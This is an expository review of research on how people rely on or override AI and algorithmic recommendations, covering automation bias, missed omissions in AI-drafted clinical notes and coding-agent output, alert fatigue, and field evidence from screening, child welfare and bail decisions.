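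*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a general model. The benefit of assistance is the value of what the software adds to the operator's own knowledge, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. If the penalty is larger than that value, the operator does better without the software. The outcome depends on how much of the software's information the operator already has. With little overlap, the advice helps even an operator who counts the shared information twice. With moderate overlap, weak software makes the operator's decisions worse and should stay switched off until it improves. With high overlap, assistance is never the best choice, and the operator should decide alone until the software is good enough to take over the decision entirely.

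In all three cases the software eventually does best alone, provided that it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This result comes from a mathematical model, and the second condition may not hold. But it suggests that a buyer should ask what information a tool uses that the operator doesn't have, as well as how accurate the tool is.

### Measuring whether operators rely on software appropriately

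Appropriate reliance means accepting recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Hospitals and factories can easily count how often operators agree with the software, but this does not measure appropriate reliance. For example, if a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, two inspectors could each follow it in 90 cases and get different results. One rejects only the ten wrong recommendations and gets every case right. The other accepts all ten wrong ones, rejects ten right ones, and gets 80 right.

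Agreement also does not show whether the advice influenced the operator, who might have given the same answer anyway. Questionnaires about trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, or have to rely on one they distrust. They found only 22 studies since 2018 that met their criteria for measuring appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of those used novices. Most of the studies asked for an answer before showing the advice and again afterwards, which lets researchers see who changed their mind and whether they should have.

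This design yields two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the software was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the software was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. Someone who always follows the software scores 100% on the first and zero on the second.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used these measures with 46 dermatology physicians, who answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance was 64.6%, so they followed the software in some cases and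 kept their own answers in others.

The second figure varied widely with what physicians thought of the software's sources. When the software was wrong, physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

The published counts are also enough to apply the formula. The software was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The assisted physicians ended up with the wrong answer in 67 of those 644 cases, and with the right answer in 31 of the 92 where the software was wrong. So f was about 0.90 and c about 0.34, when breaking even would have required a c of 0.73. The physicians did much better with the software than without it, but somewhat worse than the software alone.

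Some of the software's lead may come from the model having been trained on the test questions, which were drawn from public collections. Still, the model was not especially strong. The same retrieval system running on GPT-5 scored 93.0% on a larger set of these questions. If f stayed at 0.90, physicians could not improve on that score at any value of c.

### What the experiments show on average

The pattern in Chanda's study is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. A g of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better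 (g = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the software. This fits the figures, but they did not test it directly.

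These experiments mostly predate current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

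In the 2024 findings, explanations made no significant difference, and there were too few experiments on splitting a task to conclude much. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers, and combinations of a person and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Experiments that split the work may also differ in other ways, so this result justifies testing such designs but doesn't prove that they work.

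The best-known medical example tested software that is now outdated. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders scored the physicians' reasoning, next steps and final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% over three runs, but it was given a prompt that the researchers had refined, while the physicians wrote their own.

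Later trials found more benefit from assistance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about what to do for a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that they also took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone, and that accuracy with AI was not clearly better than that of AI alone in *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of AI as a first or second opinion. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), physicians with the model and the internet were more accurate than those with the internet alone, but when they were wrong, they were more often highly confident.

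Pooled results from the medical trials are still inconclusive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found an average gain of about 5 percentage points in two studies that scored diagnosis or management. Their prediction for a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. It seems that the 2024 finding of no benefit no longer holds in general, but that assisted physicians still often fail to beat the software.

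The strongest evidence for pairing people with software comes from medical imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists, and had 44% less reading to do. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible growths, compared with 40.4% without it.

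Neither trial tested the software alone, so neither shows that a person and software together beat either alone. Such a test would make little sense for colonoscopy, since somebody has to steer the camera and remove the growth. In work like this, or welding by hand, the practical question is whether the operator does better with the recommendation than without it.

### When the software should decide alone

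Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction, the cost of a radiologist's time and the cost of a missed diagnosis. For one common type of finding, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs a great deal, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. The most accurate division of cases made fewer errors than radiologists alone and saved about $4.90 of the $10 that each reading costs.

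Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on that experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since urged imaging departments to consider dividing work this way, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. Software can already handle some tasks by itself. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which a system that screens for eye disease met its targets with no specialist checking the images. It caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease.

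Dividing cases between people and software can also cause errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians saw an AI's predictions except those likely to mislead them. Withholding those predictions undid part of the harm from wrong predictions, but clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld a prediction missed more conditions. A rule for handing over cases therefore needs testing with the people who will receive them.

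A common objection to automation is that an average can hide rare but severe errors. The formula can account for these. If the software is right 99% of the time, with f = 0.95 and c = 0.40, the operator spoils 49.5 cases in every 1,000 and rescues 4. The check is still worth having if each rescue prevents more than about 12 times the harm that each spoiled case causes. That is plausible where a missed fault could burst a pressure vessel and a false alarm leads to an hour of grinding. But c must then be the operator's success rate on the dangerous errors, which may be lower than on ordinary ones.

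An operator can also help protect against changes in conditions that make the software less accurate. Toma and Yusupov (2026) note in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that software trained on X-rays from patients of mixed ages can fail badly on children's wrists, which have growth plates that adult wrists lack. In the first table, adding an operator lowers accuracy by half a point when the software is right 90% of the time, but raises it by 8.5 points if the software's accuracy drops to 70%. The operator therefore improves overall accuracy if the worse conditions affect more than about one case in 18. If the software is normally right 99% of the time, that threshold rises to about a third of cases.

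Operators can guard against a faulty model only if they notice the problem. Sánchez describes a widely cited failure in which a model already used in hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, scored only 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A separate study of the model's predictions revealed this, rather than routine use by clinicians. Records of operators' overrides can help answer a separate question, whether operators in the field reject the right recommendations.

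Toma and Yusupov also argue that statistics about a population cannot give certainty about one patient, so clinical judgement is still needed. This is a weak argument for keeping the clinician, because a clinician's judgement is not certain either. Their point about unusual patients is stronger, since software tends to do worst on cases that were rare in its training data. A clinician who can recognise that a patient is unusual has a reason to overrule the software.

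The best reason to keep a person involved is that they know things the software doesn't. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment did better with a clinical history that the AI never saw, and a welder may know that a plate is damp or that a joint fits badly. Future software may get some of this information, but often a person has to collect it first. Goh and colleagues warn against treating GPT-4's 92% score as support for diagnosis without a physician, partly because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case. Their trial did not test whether the model could have gathered those facts by questioning and examining the patients.

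## Why wrong recommendations get through

Whether an operator improves on good software depends heavily on c, the share of the software's wrong answers that the operator corrects. Researchers often study this by giving skilled people deliberately wrong recommendations.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists also saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had supplied. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

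| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every image came with a suggestion, so the table compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. The radiologists might have misjudged some of those 12 images by themselves, and part of the drop comes from losing a correct hint. But wrong advice also seems to do harm itself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals did significantly worse with wrong AI recommendations than at baseline.

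Operators may accept a wrong recommendation because they settle on the first answer they see, look less carefully where the software marks nothing, find checking too much work, or relax after a run of correct outputs. Some notice a problem but accept the recommendation anyway.

### Settling on the first answer

People who see an answer before they have formed their own tend to stay close to it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be the ordinary way people take advice when they are unsure.

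Wrong recommendations can mislead physicians even when consulting them is optional. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult a version in which the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

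Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in one group and 76.1% in the other.

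If these averages cover all six cases, they understate the loss on the three that contained errors. That loss would be about twice as large if both groups did equally well on the other three. Like the mammogram experiment, this trial compared wrong advice with correct advice. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not remove the effect, but not whether training reduced it.

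Anchoring cannot be the whole explanation, because the dermatology physicians in Chanda's study gave their own answers before they saw the software's. When they were right and the software was wrong, they still abandoned their answers just over a third of the time, apparently because they took the software's answer as evidence that they had made a mistake.

### Looking less where the software marks nothing

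When the software misses a problem, the operator may be less likely to find it than if the software had not been there.

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten readers from Britain's National Health Service breast-screening programme, who interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, or the share they caught, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong. Because the same readers caught more of these cancers unaided, the AI made their performance worse rather than merely failing to help. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

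*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes how such omission errors can arise. A reader may search less of the image and never see the cancer. Or the reader may see a faint patch that would normally be enough to call the patient back, but let it go because, without a mark from the software, they want stronger evidence.

Alberdi and colleagues think complacency is too simple an explanation for these errors, although people often blame it and managers respond with training. In their case study of computer-aided detection in breast screening, the software led some readers to make more errors on some cases. This could happen even when readers said they distrusted the software.

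Relying on the absence of a flag can also be reasonable. In the earlier weld example, one weld in ten had a hidden fault, and the software flagged 90% of the faulty welds and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 welds, it would leave 820 unflagged, and only 10 of those would be faulty. An inspector with limited time should spend most of it on the 180 flagged welds.

Wanting stronger evidence can also be reasonable. In the same example, the inspector's flag alone put the chance of a fault at 47%. If the software then fails to flag the weld, and its mistakes are unrelated to the inspector's, the chance falls to 9.0%, just under the one in eleven (9.1%) that justified a repair. An inspector who reasons perfectly will therefore pass this weld, and about one such weld in eleven will be faulty. Even a policy that works well on average will produce some omission errors. But an inspector who finds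 so few faults among the 820 welds the software did not flag may stop checking them, and then miss all ten faulty ones.

False marks can make omission errors more likely. Dismissing each one takes time and attention, which leaves less for the rest of the image. A correct mark surrounded by obviously false ones may also look like another false alarm. More sensitive software usually produces more false marks, so adjusting it to catch more cancers can lead readers to overlook some that they would have caught unaided.

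### The cost of checking

Liu and colleagues report that operators defer to AI more when its output is harder to confirm independently. Sánchez suggests this may be why software has helped more in mammography and colonoscopy than in open-ended diagnosis. A written diagnosis is harder to check than a marked spot on an image because checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it, so a doctor who checks one properly saves little effort. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, since the trials did not test it.

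Errors can also get through in replies to patients. Many patients now write to their doctors through an online portal, and some health systems use a language model to draft the answers. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians corrected them before "sending" the replies. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately.

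An AI-drafted reply to a patient can be polite, clear and wrong about a dose or a test result. To check it, the physician may have to open the patient's record, and by then could perhaps have written the reply unaided. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. As its title indicates, mistakes in the drafts can use up the time the drafts were meant to save. Drafts save the most time when nobody checks them, which is a problem for a safety procedure that depends on checking.

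Hospitals can measure how much of a draft the clinician changes, but the result is hard to interpret. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) examined a two-month pilot of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. In the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged.

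Physicians may have read those 143 notes and found nothing to change. In a separate part of the pilot, physicians assessed 356 drafts and had no concerns about 68% of them, so a careful physician could easily leave 15% of notes alone. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, perhaps because some physicians like to rewrite. The amount of editing doesn't show how much safer a note became, because a physician can change half the words in a safe note for style, and changing one word can make a dangerous note safe.

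### Facts that a draft leaves out

Omissions were the most common kind of error in the 356 drafts assessed at Davis. Physicians reported them in 64 notes, or 18%. They found invented statements in 41 notes, and in 33 they found statements that someone had made but that the software had misattributed or should have left out. In 19 notes, the physician rated at least one error as a potentially serious risk to the patient if nobody corrected it. One draft left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change in medication. Another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

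In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro and colleagues (2025) found an even larger share of omissions when they had people re-enact 11 real consultations in front of two commercial scribes. Of the 127 errors in the 44 resulting drafts, 88 were omissions. The researchers explain that clinicians may find omissions hard to spot because nothing on the page points to a missing fact. Clinicians have to recall it from the consultation, perhaps after seeing several other patients, whereas they only have to recognise that a false statement is wrong.

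The Davis physicians assessed their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. A physician who had forgotten a detail by then could not report it as missing, so the true share of notes with omissions may be higher than 18%.

Software that checks notes has a similar weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of notes that differed by a single error and tested whether a language model judge with the transcript would score the flawed note lower. Guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight versions of the judge, the success rate was 79% to 94% when the error was an added or altered statement, but 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

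Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. This replaces a vague question about what is missing with specific ones. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the intact ones.

Some evidence suggests that people do not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's experiment with patient messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors. One possible reason is that a patient's message is in writing, so the physician can compare it with the draft reply line by line. After a spoken consultation, the clinician may have only memory to compare with, unless the clinic keeps a transcript and the clinician opens it. This explanation would fit both sets of findings,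 but it needs a direct test. Still, the physicians in that experiment were not good at catching either kind of error.

### After a run of correct outputs

An operator who has checked the same tool many times and found nothing wrong has learned something true about its reliability, but this also makes the next check seem less worthwhile. A regular AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

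The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, which is software that writes and edits code. Their work had to pass an automatic check before they could hand it in, and the researchers told them that the check covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the check fail in two others, and had a silent defect, which the check did not detect, in the remaining two.

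The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24. When they had completed one correct task in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the drop may not mean that a single success restored their trust. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one (40% against 39%). The researchers call the result suggestive.

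The finding about confidence is firmer. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the silent defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking them "are you sure?" would have identified few of these failures. Time was a better guide. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

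A synergic welding machine gives its user long runs of good settings, at least in a shop that mostly makes the same joints. Welders may well check the preset less and less, and then miss a case where it does not suit the joint. The programmers' results make this plausible but don't establish that it happens among welders. Welders also get immediate feedback from the arc, which the programmers did not get from a silent defect.

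### Seeing the problem and letting the answer stand

Checking does not help if the operator checks the wrong thing or misreads the result. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each of the 43 tasks where the defect survived:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
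| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the total was not zero, but to think of that test, they had to ask what could go wrong with refunds in particular. Most failures came from checks that were too general, but in nine tasks the participant had evidence of the defect and it still remained.

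*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) also found a gap between noticing an error and acting on it, though with a more innocent explanation. The researchers asked 12 people with teaching experience to score teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores in view, some of which had been changed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The raters clearly disagreed with 44% of these planted errors and 10% of the AI's accurate scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. But the raters revised their own scores only slightly more often after a planted error (21%) than after an accurate AI score (17%).

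Reluctance to make changes can preserve either the operator's judgement or the software's mistake, depending on which was entered first. In this experiment, the rater's own score was already on the form, so leaving it unchanged was often the right response to a planted error. When software drafts a note, a clinician who has a slight doubt but changes nothing signs a note that contains the software's error.

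### Whether experience protects

Experience helps, but not enough to rely on. In Dratsch's experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got over half of the images with wrong suggestions wrong. Liu and colleagues also report that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with incorrect AI output.

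The type of experience matters. Among the programmers, beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These percentages are rough because the beginner group had only six people and the advanced group seven. Regularly handing work to AI agents made no detectable difference to how well people caught the agents' errors.

Expertise in a neighbouring subject may not be enough either. One video in the study by Dong and colleagues put DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The raters knew about teaching, but catching this error required knowledge of biology. The AI flagged the mistake, while all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

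If what holds for radiologists and programmers also holds for welders, someone who has made many vertical joints by hand should be quicker to reject a preset meant for a horizontal joint than someone who has used the machine for years on a single kind of joint. Knowing the machine's menus well would help less.

### How often people catch errors in practice

Some results are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues tested AMIE, an experimental medical AI from Google, on the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one general cardiologist wrote an assessment with AMIE's help and another wrote one without it. More specialised cardiologists then graded both without knowing which was which. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3%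 of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones.

The cardiologists who used AMIE reported hallucinations (statements that the records did not support) in about 8% of cases. In one case, AMIE described a heart muscle abnormality that was not in the imaging report, then withdrew it when the cardiologist questioned it. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists who oversee the model identify its hallucinations most of the time. Their evidence for this is weak because the cardiologists could report only the hallucinations they noticed, and without an independent count the share they caught is unknown.

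The graders' results are better evidence because they did not depend on what the cardiologists noticed. The assisted assessments had fewer errors in total, even counting any that AMIE introduced. The conditions were also favourable, since the cardiologists had the original scans and test results and could question the model about anything that looked odd.

Clinicians reject many wrong recommendations in ordinary work too. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms, traces of the heart's electrical activity that machines have long interpreted. When the machine wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, far less often than in the mammogram experiment. The wrong diagnoses still led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

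Low use of AI drafts is weak evidence that clinicians are careful, because ignoring a draft is different from finding its mistakes. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients. But the software drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that received no reply.

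One objection to experiments with planted errors is that they contain far too many. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms in Dratsch's test set, half of the cases in Qazi's flawed group and 22% of the drafts in Biro's message study. Sánchez notes that Dratsch's rate is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Dratsch's results show that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

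The number of errors that reach patients depends on how often the software is wrong, so the experiments are a poor basis for predicting it. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study misrated 54.5% of the images that came with wrong suggestions. With suggestions wrong 30% of the time, that comes to about 16 wrong ratings per 100 images. If the software were wrong 3% of the time and the radiologists missed the same share, there would be fewer than two.

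But operators may catch a smaller proportion of errors when errors are rare, because a doubt about the software is then less likely to be justified. Suppose an operator doubts 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If 30% of recommendations are wrong, 77% of the operator's doubts are correct. If only 1% are wrong, about 7% of the doubts are correct. An operator who keeps following up doubts and finding nothing will reasonably start to ignore the weaker ones, including some that are correct.

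Operators who check recommendations find errors less often when the software is rarely wrong. If a proper check takes two minutes, an operator who checks everything spends about seven minutes for each error present when 30% of recommendations are wrong, and more than three hours when 1% are wrong. At the lower rate, the operator also sees too few errors to learn what they typically look like.

None of the experiments described here varied the error rate while keeping everything else the same, so they do not show how large this effect is. The programmers' poor results after a correct task are consistent with this effect, but they come from very little data. A hospital or factory could quickly measure its own operators' value of c with a test in which half the recommendations are wrong, but this may make the operators look more alert than they are at work. At an error rate of 1%, it would take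 3,000 cases to see how they handle 30 wrong recommendations.

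## When operators reject recommendations, and whether it helps

Operators accept some wrong recommendations, but they also reject many, including some that were right. Sometimes they have information the software lacks, or they have seen it make mistakes and no longer trust it. If a system gives enough false alarms, people get into the habit of dismissing alarms without reading them. A log that records only the override does not show the reason for it.

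### Knowing something the software doesn't

The Chinese online retailer Alibaba uses an algorithm to recommend box sizes to its warehouse workers. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a study in which workers packed some orders in smaller boxes than the algorithm recommended. The algorithm had not accounted for items that fold or squash, which workers could identify by handling them. Economists call this private information, meaning information available to the operator but not to the software.

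Workers in the same warehouses also switched to larger boxes, possibly because these take less effort to pack. This override may help the worker but harm the company. Similarly, a welder might turn up the wire speed because the gap between the plates is wider than usual, or to finish before the shift ends.

### Distrust after an error

Some people stop using a tool's recommendations after seeing that it can be wrong, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews research finding that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat a mistake, and that some prefer human judgement even with clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. Letting people adjust the algorithm's output a little makes them more willing to use it.

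After software makes an error, operators should often trust it only slightly less. If a tool has been right in 45 of 50 cases and then gets the next one wrong, its record drops from 90% to 88%. The operator should react more strongly if the error reveals a whole class of failures. A welder who finds that a preset is far too hot for a vertical joint has good reason to distrust it on every vertical joint, though not on horizontal ones.

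De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where somebody could in principle find out the right answer now. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts of what people will do. People have more occasion to distrust forecasts, because even the best possible forecast of human behaviour will often look wrong afterwards. There are exceptions to this division. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment gave an AI too little weight on a diagnostic task.

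### Warnings that are mostly false

A warning system can be accurate and still give mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose software checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. It flags 90% of the dangerous prescriptions and only 5% of the safe ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 prescriptions.

| Dangerous prescriptions | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
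|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

In the last row, a clinician who judged every alert perfectly would override 98% of them and prevent nine dangerous prescriptions. A clinician who closed every alert without reading it would have almost the same override rate, 100%, but would prevent none.

A hospital could ask reviewers to judge from patients' records which overrides were appropriate. This is better than counting overrides, but it can still mislead. The clinician who reads nothing would have about 500 appropriate overrides out of 509, or 98%. Reviewers would need to look separately at the nine correct alerts to distinguish this clinician from one who reads the alerts.

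Clinicians who see hundreds of false alerts usually develop what hospitals call alert fatigue. They learn to dismiss alerts quickly, including correct ones.

A less sensitive system may therefore prevent more harm. Suppose clinicians read only a third of the 509 alerts, and so act on three of the nine correct ones. The hospital then raises the threshold, and the software flags eight dangerous prescriptions and 100 safe ones. If clinicians now read half the alerts, they will act on four correct ones, although the software misses one more dangerous prescription than before. The hospital would have to test whether clinicians would read a larger share of the alerts.

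### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues found a case of operators rejecting wrong recommendations in real work. Call workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. The tool labeled a report "mandatory screen-in" if it predicted a high enough risk that the child would be removed from home. A call worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

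The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed some wrong values into the scores, such as zeros for families that had a history. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. They used 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding cases where the workers had no choice.

The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but investigations shifted towards families with high scores. Even so, they investigated only 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. When the tool showed a middling score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others.

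These workers often noticed what the software had missed, unlike the British mammogram readers in the eye-tracking study. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. The workers had heard the call and could look up the original records, where the family's history was correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the tool gave them only a number, without an explanation that might have discouraged them from looking further. The study could not test these reasons separately.

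The researchers judged the call workers' decisions partly by whether a social worker opened a case after visiting the family. In the group with middling scores, social workers opened cases for more than half of the investigated families whose risk the tool had understated, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the call workers had noticed real problems. But the decision to open a case is another official's judgement, not a direct measure of harm to the child, and it exists only for families that someone visited. The recalculated score is also an imperfect measure of a family's risk. Many of the errors were small, so some of the families counted as wrongly labelled may have needed a visit anyway.

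A later trial in another county, reported in Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025), used a better measure. It linked children in reported families to hospital records, which include serious injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family. In a sample of 4,681, the researchers randomly selected the families for whom teams of about five social workers could consult a similar score. Consulting it was voluntary, and the teams did so in at least 73% of the decisions where they could.

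Children's hospital admissions for injury fell by 21% when the teams had the score, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The teams did not simply send more investigators to families with high scores. Their notes suggest that they spent more of the discussion on things the score left out, such as recent changes in the family. The gains were largest in complicated cases.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, and that forcing them to investigate every family above a threshold would not have helped. The evidence for these claims is weaker because the algorithm never decided cases alone, which would have been illegal and impractical, so the comparison rests on statistical estimates.

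### Judges who mostly did worse

The evidence from American bail courts is much less favourable to discretion. A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city. An algorithm recommended release or detention based mostly on the defendant's age, criminal record and current charges. The judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations, 54% of its detention recommendations and 18% overall.

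The law gave the judges the narrow aim of releasing most people while limiting misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. A judge who releases only the safest defendants will see little misconduct, so comparing raw misconduct rates would favor strict judges. The researchers therefore compared each judge's rate with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

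On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

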